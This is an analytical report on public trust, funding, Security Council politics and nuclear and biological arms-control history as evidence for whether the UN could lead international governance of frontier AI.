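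### Opinion in 37 countries

In the newest large survey, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 45,658 adults between February and May 2026. It asked whether they had a "very favorable, somewhat favorable, somewhat unfavorable, or very unfavorable opinion" of the UN (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that the median across the 37 countries was 55% favourable and 37% unfavourable.

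Countries vary widely around that median. In Sweden 74% have a favourable opinion, and in Indonesia and Kenya 72% do, compared with 36% in Japan, 32% in Turkey and 18% in Israel. Majorities in 23 of the 37 countries have a favourable opinion. India's 40% mostly reflects a lack of opinion rather than distrust, because only 18% of Indians have an unfavourable opinion and the rest gave none.

Pew surveyed three of the five permanent members of the Security Council and found majority support for the UN in each: 65% in the United Kingdom, 54% in the United States and 51% in France. It didn't survey China or Russia, which is a serious gap because an agreement on frontier AI would fail without China.

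Views of the United Nations have become less favourable. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found a median of 61% favourable, but across only 25 countries, so part of the fall to 55% may come from the choice of countries. Comparisons within each country are more reliable, and they show that the favourable share has fallen in ten countries and risen only in Sri Lanka since Pew last asked, in 2024 or 2025. It fell from 80% to 63% in Nigeria and from 83% to 67% in the Philippines, while South Korea's 61% is the lowest since Pew began asking there in 2007. The American decline was much smaller, from 57% to 54%. Majorities in eight of the ten countries still view the UN favourably.

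In 21 of the countries, adults under 35 are more likely than those over 50 to view the UN favorably, by as much as 23 percentage points in Italy. Pew has found this pattern before, so people may come to like the UN less as they age, which makes the gap weak evidence that support will grow as the young replace the old.

### How the question changes the American answer

Someone can view an institution favourably and still think it useless, so the results of polls of Americans depend heavily on the question asked. The table combines Pew's result with two other polls. Semafor's *Americans think UN is doing a poor job, poll shows* (2025) reported the Gallup poll in September 2025, and Napolitan News Service (2026) published a late-April poll of 1,000 registered voters.

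| Question | Americans who agree | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Should the United States remain a member of the UN? | 79% | Gallup, 2025 |
| Does the UN play a necessary role in the world? | 60% | Gallup, 2025 |
| Do you have a favourable opinion of the UN? | 54% | Fagan and Armeli, 2026 |
| Does the UN support America's interests? | 41% | Napolitan News Service, 2026 |
| Is the UN doing a good job with the problems it faces? | 32% | Gallup, 2025 |
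| Should the UN have a leading role, in which nations must follow its policies? | 19% | Gallup, 2025 |

Defenders of the UN can truthfully cite the 79% and critics the 19%, as the answers are broadly consistent. Most Americans want the UN to exist and their country to belong to it, but they think it performs badly and don't want it giving orders.

Gallup first asked Americans in 1953 whether the UN was doing a good job, and in every poll since March 2003 fewer than half have said that it was. The lowest figure was 26%, in 2009. Suspicion that the UN works against the United States has grown faster than dissatisfaction with its performance. In February 2025, 51% of voters told Napolitan that the UN supported America's interests and 25% that it opposed them. By April 2026 the gap had shrunk from 26 points to 6.

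American opinion divides mainly by party. In the Gallup poll, 75% of Republicans said the UN was doing a poor job, 70% wanted to cut its funding, and 36% wanted to leave, up from 19% in 2005. Democrats were evenly split on its performance, and 52% wanted to increase its funding. Pew finds a similar gap by ideology, with 76% of liberals and 35% of conservatives viewing the UN favourably. But 63% of Republicans would stay in the UN, and the share who consider it necessary has fallen more among Democrats (16 points) than among Republicans (nine) since 2019. An American promise to a UN body on AI would probably be at some risk whenever the presidency changed parties, though leaving the UN isn't popular with either party.

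### The UN compared with other institutions

People who say that the UN lacks trust should be able to name something that people trust more. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) asked 33,938 people in 28 countries, including China, how much they trusted institutions and groups to do what is right. It counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as trust. It found that 76% trusted scientists, 64% business, 58% non-governmental organisations and 53% government.

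Edelman's list doesn't include the UN. Pew's 55% for the UN is close to Edelman's 53% for government, but this may be a coincidence because the two firms asked different questions in different countries. A fair comparison needs the same people to rate both on the same scale. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, collected such ratings for the UN, national governments and technology companies in seven countries. They report that people generally trusted the companies more than the governments, but they used the UN ratings only to divide their sample into groups.

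A comparison between trust in the UN and trust in a possible replacement, such as a club of states that lead in AI, would be still more useful. Edelman's figures on foreign companies give a rough hint. 52% of people outside the United States trust companies headquartered there, and 44% of people outside China trust Chinese companies. Companies aren't governments, but this is some reason to doubt that an institution run from Washington or Beijing would begin with more public trust than the UN has. Edelman also classes 70% of people as hesitant or unwilling to trust someone whose values, sources of information, approach to problems or background differ from their own, and any international body needs that kind of trust.

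### An experiment on who should govern AI

Lundgren and Tallberg mainly wanted to find out how people want governments or companies to regulate AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal's goal was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

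Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the proposals' features were combined at random, the experiment can separate the effect of each one. International rules were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be chosen than national ones, and rules written by governments had about the same advantage over rules written by companies. Safety had a 12.5-point advantage over innovation. People apparently care much more about what rules are for than about who makes them, which is mildly encouraging for any institution that can show it protects people.

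The pooled result conceals a split between the countries:

| Country | Advantage of international over national rules | Advantage of safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 points | 14.2 points |
| India | 5.4 | 3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 21.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 22.2 |
| United States | 0.4 (not significant) | 16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | 1.3 (not significant) |

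The two countries that matter most to an AI agreement are the two whose citizens don't prefer international rules. The Chinese preference for national rules was slight, though. A gap of four points means that, other things being equal, Chinese respondents chose national rules about 52 times in 100 and international ones about 48 times. Their preference for governments over technology firms was much stronger, at more than ten points.

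Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5 points, but Chinese respondents strongly favoured national rules there and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, which finds that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. If they are right, the split comes from China and the United States being ahead in AI, not necessarily from different values, and it could narrow if people in either country began to fear that it would lose its lead.

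The experiment is limited as evidence about the UN because it described the international option as rules agreed by many countries and didn't mention the UN. People with more confidence in the UN were only slightly more supportive of international rules, so a government could probably win support for an AI treaty from voters who dislike the UN, but the UN's supporters might not demand one. The questions were also about jobs, policing and weapons, and people might answer differently about a risk of extinction. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them barely changed the results. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to say they preferred an outside authority to their own state, even in an anonymous survey.

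Average citizens don't negotiate treaties, so it helps to know whether elites think differently. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules. But very few of these prosperous citizens can be ministers, generals or heads of AI laboratories, whose trust would matter far more.

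### Fear of AI and fear of China

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a March and April 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The UN wasn't on the list. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who picked an option, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Worry about AI and worry about China led to different choices.

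Many of the same people saw AI as a contest between nations. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude affected people's choices while holding the others constant. Each extra point in how important people considered monitoring advanced AI raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

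This only partly fits the theory of shared danger. People who worry about the technology tend to favour cooperation, while those who worry about the rival tend to favour their own government, and many Americans worry about both. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China, Germany and the United States, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps some people who find AI dangerous conclude that their own side should have it.

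*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), Change Research's February survey of 1,741 registered American voters, found that respondents consistently chose rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in its development until it is proven safe.

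Support for a pause may be weaker than that figure suggests. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters several approaches in June 2026, and a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or almost no rules. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a pause with conditions isn't a ban. But people often approve of a strong measure when a pollster describes it alone, then choose a milder one when it's available. People who support strict rules at home may also not support a treaty, which would require the United States to trust China to comply too.

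### Trust and the five tasks

Most people in most of the countries Pew surveyed think well of the UN, so the premise that it lacks trust is too broad as a claim about the public. The premise is more plausible for some of the five tasks of governing a dangerous technology than for others.

The UN has its best chance of leading in establishing facts, because it can draw on people's existing trust in scientists. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Americans put international scientific organisations among their top three choices to determine how both expert-level and superhuman AI develop, ahead of technology companies, which came fourth. This result and Edelman's 76% trust figure for scientists favour a body such as the UN's Scientific Panel, as long as people see its members as scientists rather than government delegates.

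American support for UN rule-setting depends on whether the rules are binding. Gallup found that 19% of Americans want nations to have to follow UN policies, 42% want the UN to set policies that countries may decline to follow, and a third want it to serve mainly as a forum. The UN could therefore recommend standards for AI with majority support in the United States. A UN body that could order an American company to stop training a model would have far less support, unless opinion changed a great deal after an accident.

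For verification, distrust of the other side may matter more than distrust of the UN. An older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, as did 66% of Democrats. That distrust could be a reason to refuse a treaty, but it could equally be a reason to insist on inspectors, since nobody needs inspectors for a partner they already trust. The poll doesn't show whether Americans would believe a UN inspector who reported that China was complying.

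Public opinion matters least in enforcement and emergencies. Majority support for the UN in Sweden or Kenya can't stop a permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing action against itself. The people whose trust matters in these cases are a few leaders and their military, intelligence and technical advisers, and hardly any of them answer polls.

Researchers could get somewhat closer to that group. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks they see and the most promising ways to deal with them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says experts in the two countries may agree unexpectedly. Even a perfect survey of experts would not answer the most important question, whether either government would let foreigners examine its most powerful systems. A government willing to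 do so might still hide this from a pollster to avoid weakening its position before negotiations.

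## The UN's money, staff and Security Council record

Governments' payments, votes and withdrawals are better evidence than surveys of what they will do for the UN, because governments can hide their opinions more easily than their actions. The same records can be used to test the premise that the UN lacks the capacity to lead.

### The 2026 budget and who hasn't paid

Members pay assessed contributions into two main budgets. The regular budget covers the UN's core work, including disarmament, and the peacekeeping budget pays for missions in the field. Voluntary contributions are separate, and a donor can cut them without breaking any rule. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the UN is short of both assessed and voluntary contributions, for different reasons.

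The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* puts this $270 million, or about 7%, below the 2025 budget. Reports often cite a 15% cut, which is the figure Guterres proposed. He must have measured it from a different base, because $270 million is far less than 15% of the 2025 total.

On 13 October 2026 Guterres proposed $3.3 billion for 2027. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) describes this as a cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2%. But subtracting $40.8 million from $3.45 billion leaves $3.41 billion, not $3.3 billion, so the two totals can't cover exactly the same items. The proposal is best read as a small further cut after a large one.

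Counts of lost jobs vary too. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary by the financial controller Jose Navarro, says the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January, while the American mission to the UN claims nearly 2,600. In October, Guterres put the figure at 3,116 regular-budget posts. By any of these counts, the Secretariat has lost close to a fifth of its posts.

Unpaid dues are a bigger problem than the cuts.

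| Date in 2026 | Budget | Total unpaid | Owed by the United States | Owed by China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Regular | $2.80 billion | $2.04 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 30 April | Peacekeeping | $3.54 billion | $2.25 billion | $0.87 billion |
| 30 September | Regular | $1.46 billion | $1.31 billion | Nothing for 2026 |
| 30 September | Peacekeeping | $4.1 billion | $2.95 billion | About $0.7 billion (implied) |

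The April figures come from the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026) and NDTV (2026). Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) gives the American debts for September, and Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) gives the totals for that month. India told the Assembly's budget committee that two members owed about 88% of the peacekeeping debt. If the second member is China, it owes roughly $0.7 billion of that debt.

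Estimates of the American share of the regular-budget debt range from 73% to 95%. They may all be correct, because the share rises during the year as other members pay their bills. The 73% estimate is for the end of April, and the share had reached about 90% by the end of September.

The United States owed the UN about $4 billion in total in February, about $5 billion in August and $4.26 billion at the end of September. The debt grows between payments because the UN keeps issuing new bills, especially for peacekeeping. Part of it would grow under any president, because Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25% in 1994 but the UN charges 26.15%. On the current $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget, the difference is about $59 million a year.

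The United States paid nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). On 15 September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million towards peacekeeping. NDTV reports that these payments removed the immediate threat to the US vote in the General Assembly in 2027, which may help explain the timing.

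China paid its regular-budget dues for 2026 in full by September. News reports describe a payment of $641.4 million on 1 September, but that is probably China's bill for the whole year, since it owed only $429 million in April. In *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticises China for paying extremely late.

### How late payment disables an approved budget

The Secretariat can spend its approved budget only if it has the cash. In 2025 members paid 76.7% of what they owed for the year. To meet its payroll that September, the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from its Working Capital Fund, a reserve for cash shortfalls. It then took $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals, and it began 2026 with no reserves.

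If money doesn't arrive until December, the UN can't use it to hire a scientist it needed in March. The Secretariat has to leave the job empty and ends the year having spent less than its budget allowed. Until 2026, the rules made matters worse by treating this underspending as a saving that the UN had to return to its members.

Suppose members approve a budget of 100 but pay only 77. The Secretariat spends 77 and records 23 as unspent. Under the old rule, it had to credit members with that 23 against a future bill, although it had never received the money. The next budget of 100 would bring in at most 77, and if members again paid 77% of what they owed, it would bring in about 59. The real decline is slower because credits come with a delay and members pay off some old debts. Even members in arrears received credits, and The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) puts the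 American credit for 2024 at about $65 million.

Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, warned in May 2026 that the rule would force the UN to return about $1.3 billion in 2027. On 30 June the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent funds only if it holds the cash. This removes one cause of the decline but doesn't make member states pay what they owe.

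The date the UN expected to run out of money kept getting later. In January, Guterres said it could be July, according to Newsday. In May, Pollard said mid-August. On 1 July, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August". He said he would pay for the September meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

The UN avoided running out of cash because its two largest contributors paid in September. The Secretariat lasted until then partly by slowing its spending, so the crisis did damage, although a critic could point to the September payments and conclude that UN officials exaggerate. Depending every autumn on two payments, both from governments it might need to confront, is a serious weakness for an institution that might have to respond to a pandemic or an AI accident.

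### What the world spends on watching dangerous technologies

The UN spends very little on existential technological threats. The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity alongside their other work, and the Secretariat office that supports them is small. At their 2022 review conference, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention increased the staff of its support unit from three to four. The unit organises meetings and collects reports, and has no inspectors.

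The bodies that do inspect are larger and are not part of the Secretariat. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an annual budget of $91 million and about 500 staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has around 2,500 staff and a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million, of which more than a third pays for checking that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

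Britain's commitment to its AI Safety Institute works out at £50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's global budget. Chatham House's estimate of weekly spending by the major private laboratories implies more than £5.2 billion a year, about twice the UN's regular budget.

An inspector doesn't need to outspend the company or state it inspects, so the UN's position is less hopeless than these comparisons make it look. The IAEA spends far less than governments spend on reactors because operators must keep records and inspectors only have to check them. Checking an AI developer could be cheap for the same reason. Inspectors could compare records of chip purchases with the chips in a data centre, or test a finished model that cost billions to train. A legal right of entry would help them more than a larger budget.

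Verification still requires a minimum of money and staff. Testing a frontier model takes computing power and specialists, whom companies can pay much more than a public body can. Four people can't inspect the world's biological laboratories. The UN appears to have enough money to establish facts through a panel of outside experts, but not nearly enough for verification. Judging by the IAEA, closing that gap would cost perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year. The great powers could easily afford this, and the United States alone owes the UN about ten times as much.

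The reliability of funding may matter more than its size. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, and its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that it would pause operational activities in December. Those activities include deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of chemical weapons that the former government never declared. A fairly small unpaid sum can therefore interrupt the destruction of chemical weapons.

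### Vetoes since 2022

The Security Council depends more on votes than on money. Ara, a Catalan newspaper, counts 327 vetoes over eight decades, or about four a year. The Soviet Union and Russia have cast just over 100, the United States almost 90 and China about 20, not counting vetoes of membership applications and candidates for Secretary-General. Britain and France last used the veto in 1989.

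The table counts whole draft resolutions, not single paragraphs or amendments. A draft that two permanent members vetoed appears in both of their columns.

| Year | Drafts vetoed | By Russia | By the United States | By China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both of the 2025 vetoes concerned the Middle East, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's official list, *Security Council*. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) welcomed the fall in vetoes from 2024 but said that the way members often use the veto still raises serious concerns. Fewer vetoes don't necessarily mean more agreement, because governments may not put forward a draft they expect to lose.

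The Council still passes dozens of resolutions every year, and most vetoes have nothing to do with existential technologies. Three vetoes in this period are much more relevant than the rest. In May 2022 Russia and China blocked new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing sanctions. A month later it vetoed an American and Japanese draft that called on states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit.

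The North Korean cases are discouraging because all five permanent members once wanted to stop the North Korean programme, and the Council voted for the sanctions unanimously. After relations among the five worsened, one veto was enough to remove the monitors. An AI inspectorate that needed the Council to renew its mandate every year would run the same risk. If the mandate continued until the Council voted to end it, the veto would protect the inspectors, since any one permanent member could keep them in place.

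### Ten straw polls for a Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Council had not agreed on a successor. The Council holds secret straw polls before the formal vote, which any permanent member can veto. In each poll, members mark every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The National reported the first poll on 30 July. The tenth took place on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), and leaked results put four of the eight candidates ahead of the rest.

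| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The figures come from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Infokava, relaying another outlet's leak, gives Rodrigues-Birkett seven votes against instead of five. Grynspan has more than enough support to win if the permanent members stop objecting. Nusseibeh entered the race only in October. The number of permanent members against her fell from three to one in ten days, but she is still one vote short of the nine she needs.

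Grossi runs the IAEA, so he has more experience of inspecting a dangerous technology than the other candidates. He also has the most opposition from permanent members. The ballots are secret, so it's unclear whether they don't want an inspector in charge or oppose him for other reasons.

Infokava says that ten rounds equal the record set in 1996, and that Guterres needed only six in 2016. In 1996 the Council still settled on Kofi Annan in mid-December, after the United States had vetoed a second term for his predecessor. The UN also survived a complete failure to agree in 1950, when the General Assembly extended the term of Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, says that all fifteen members want a decision this year but that the Council may have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker if the deadlock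 continues.

The deadlock is only modest evidence of how the permanent members would handle an existential threat. Choosing a Secretary-General means dividing influence between rivals, and none of them faces a catastrophe if the talks drag on. They might agree more quickly on a danger that frightened all of them. But they have known for five years when this job would become vacant, and it carries little power. If they can't fill it on time, nobody should count on them to appoint the head of a strong AI agency quickly. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, who had been fairly confident of a deal before Christmas, now says that a vacancy becomes more credible every day.

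### The American withdrawals

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, counts 31 of them as UN bodies. Human Rights Watch says that more than half are affiliated with the UN, perhaps because it includes some bodies that have ties to the UN but aren't part of it. The administration had already announced withdrawals from the World Health Organization, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the Human Rights Council.

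The withdrawals are selective, and the United States remains a member of the UN with a seat and veto in the Security Council. It also remains in the IAEA, which suggests it will still belong to an international inspectorate that serves its interests. The withdrawals do more damage to efforts against engineered pathogens, because any system run by the World Health Organization now lacks one of the countries with the most advanced biotechnology.

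American reluctance to pay the UN predates Trump's presidency. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* notes that Congress has at times tied funding to specific reforms and withheld money from UN activities it disliked. The United States could therefore rejoin the agencies under a new president and still not pay in full.

### Whether the members are to blame

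Defenders of the UN reply that its members are to blame for almost all of this. In May, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, complained that one member accounted for a disproportionate share of the debt "despite having the capacity to pay" (United Nations, 2026). On this view, members' failure to pay is no reason to close the UN, and any successor would have the same members and the same problem.

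The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026), by Thibault Camelli and Ronny Patz, largely supports the diagnosis. It sorts reforms by who has the authority to make them. A Secretary-General can base the budget on realistic assumptions about payment, protect core functions and refuse donations with harmful conditions, but only governments can make each other pay on time or change the balance between assessed and voluntary money. Navarro similarly argues that a leaner budget can't fix non-payment, and that hiring freezes and emergency borrowing are signs of insolvency, not of reform.

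American critics think this lets the UN off too lightly. Waltz says its budget has tripled and asks whether there has been three times as much peace. If governments withhold money because the UN performs badly, the debts are partly its own fault. The events of 2026 give this some support, since the Trump administration made its largest payment after the UN had cut its budget and staff, though it may have paid as much to avoid losing its Assembly vote as in response to any reform. But withholding money also makes performance worse, and an organisation is unlikely to become more efficient when it doesn't know whether it can pay its staff in September.

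Even if the members are entirely to blame for the UN's limited capacity, that doesn't help anyone who needs AI inspectors next year. Blaming the members works better as an objection to the alternatives, and the OPCW is the best evidence for it. The OPCW is an independent body with its own treaty, membership and budget, and it does a narrow technical job, yet American non-payment has hurt it as badly as it has hurt the UN. A new global AI agency that relied on the same kind of dues would probably be just as vulnerable.

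The reply is less convincing against a small-group agreement. A few states that each wanted an inspectorate would have a stronger reason to pay for it than 193 states have to pay for everything the UN does. But the group would depend more on each member. If five states shared the cost equally and one stopped paying, the inspectorate would lose 20% of its income, close to the 22% share that the United States owes the UN. The other four could cover the gap if they cared enough, but UN members could do that now and mostly don't.

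Better financial rules would help either kind of institution. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA could lose a quarter of its income for a year and keep working if it had a reserve of about €100 million. Governments could pay into the reserve before inspections started, while they still wanted the agreement. The reserve would take away the easiest way to stop inspections, which is to withhold money, but a government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

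## How earlier dangerous technologies were governed

Governments have argued about admitting inspectors since 1946, when the UN first tried to control nuclear weapons. That attempt failed, but some later efforts to control dangerous technologies worked very well. For each case, it helps to know who led, what the UN added, whether anyone could check compliance, and what happened to states that cheated.

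### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon concluded that inspections alone would never be enough. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. The plants would be spread across countries so that no state could seize them all if the system broke down. Inspectors could easily identify violations, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

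Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the American delegation, presented a harsher version on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

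Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the American plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have collected the information, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

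Wallace also thought Baruch was arguing over the wrong issue. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which other states could wage whatever the voting rules were. The Soviet government had accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but Baruch wouldn't compromise on punishments. Time's *Atomic Age* reports that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility.

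On 30 December ten countries voted for the American principles and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, makes clear that it took place in the commission.) The General Assembly endorsed the plan in 1948 by 40 votes to 6. Neither vote stopped the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

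Zaidi and Dafoe think a better negotiator probably would not have succeeded. Any monitoring strict enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also saw no hurry, since they expected their atomic monopoly to last for years. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think a deal possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. The UN supplied a forum, expert studies and a large majority, but these could not replace an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

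### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Two decades later the same two powers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which mainly concerned other countries' nuclear weapons. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The General Assembly commended the final text, and the treaty entered into force in 1970. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

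The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty's other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civil nuclear technology.

The IAEA checks the second promise, mostly by bookkeeping. Each non-nuclear state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, relying on seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, either of which is roughly enough for a bomb. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer.

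This method works badly against a state that hides a whole programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Most states have accepted it, but the treaty doesn't require them to.

How violators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are treated has depended on the great powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme after secret talks with Washington and London. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United States did so soon after, both without the Security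 Council's authorisation. A wider American and Israeli war with Iran began in late February 2026, according to Review Nepal.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so low. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop South Korea and Taiwan. But inspectors made it easier for countries to believe that their neighbours weren't building bombs either. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, then joined the treaty and let the IAEA check its account of the programme.

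### Nuclear arms control after New START

The nuclear-weapon states have kept their own promise much less well. The United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War, but mostly through treaties with each other. New START, the last of these, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two countries inspected each other's bases, and no UN body took part.

Russia halted New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023 (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), although both sides said they were still observing the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *Four options for arms control after New START*, Woolf (2026) regrets losing the monitoring as well as the limits, because the monitoring had helped each side avoid assuming the worst about the other.

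President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the limits and asked for a deal that includes China. Fakti's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026) reports that American officials met their Russian counterparts in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, but that a Chinese ambassador had ruled out three-way negotiations. China's reluctance is understandable because its arsenal is much smaller. Review Nepal puts it at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A common ceiling at China's level would require the other two to give up nearly nine tenths of their weapons, while one at their level would restrain China very little.

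Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far from enough. All five nuclear-weapon states made the same declaration in 2022, and the dialogue they began in 2010 has produced no tangible results on disarmament. As of December, no negotiations are under way. This should worry supporters of small-group agreements, because these powers failed to make progress on disarmament even without a veto or 190 other governments to block them.

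### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also came out of a bargain between the superpowers. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a common draft in 1971, and the treaty entered into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use, but it did not set up an inspection body. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

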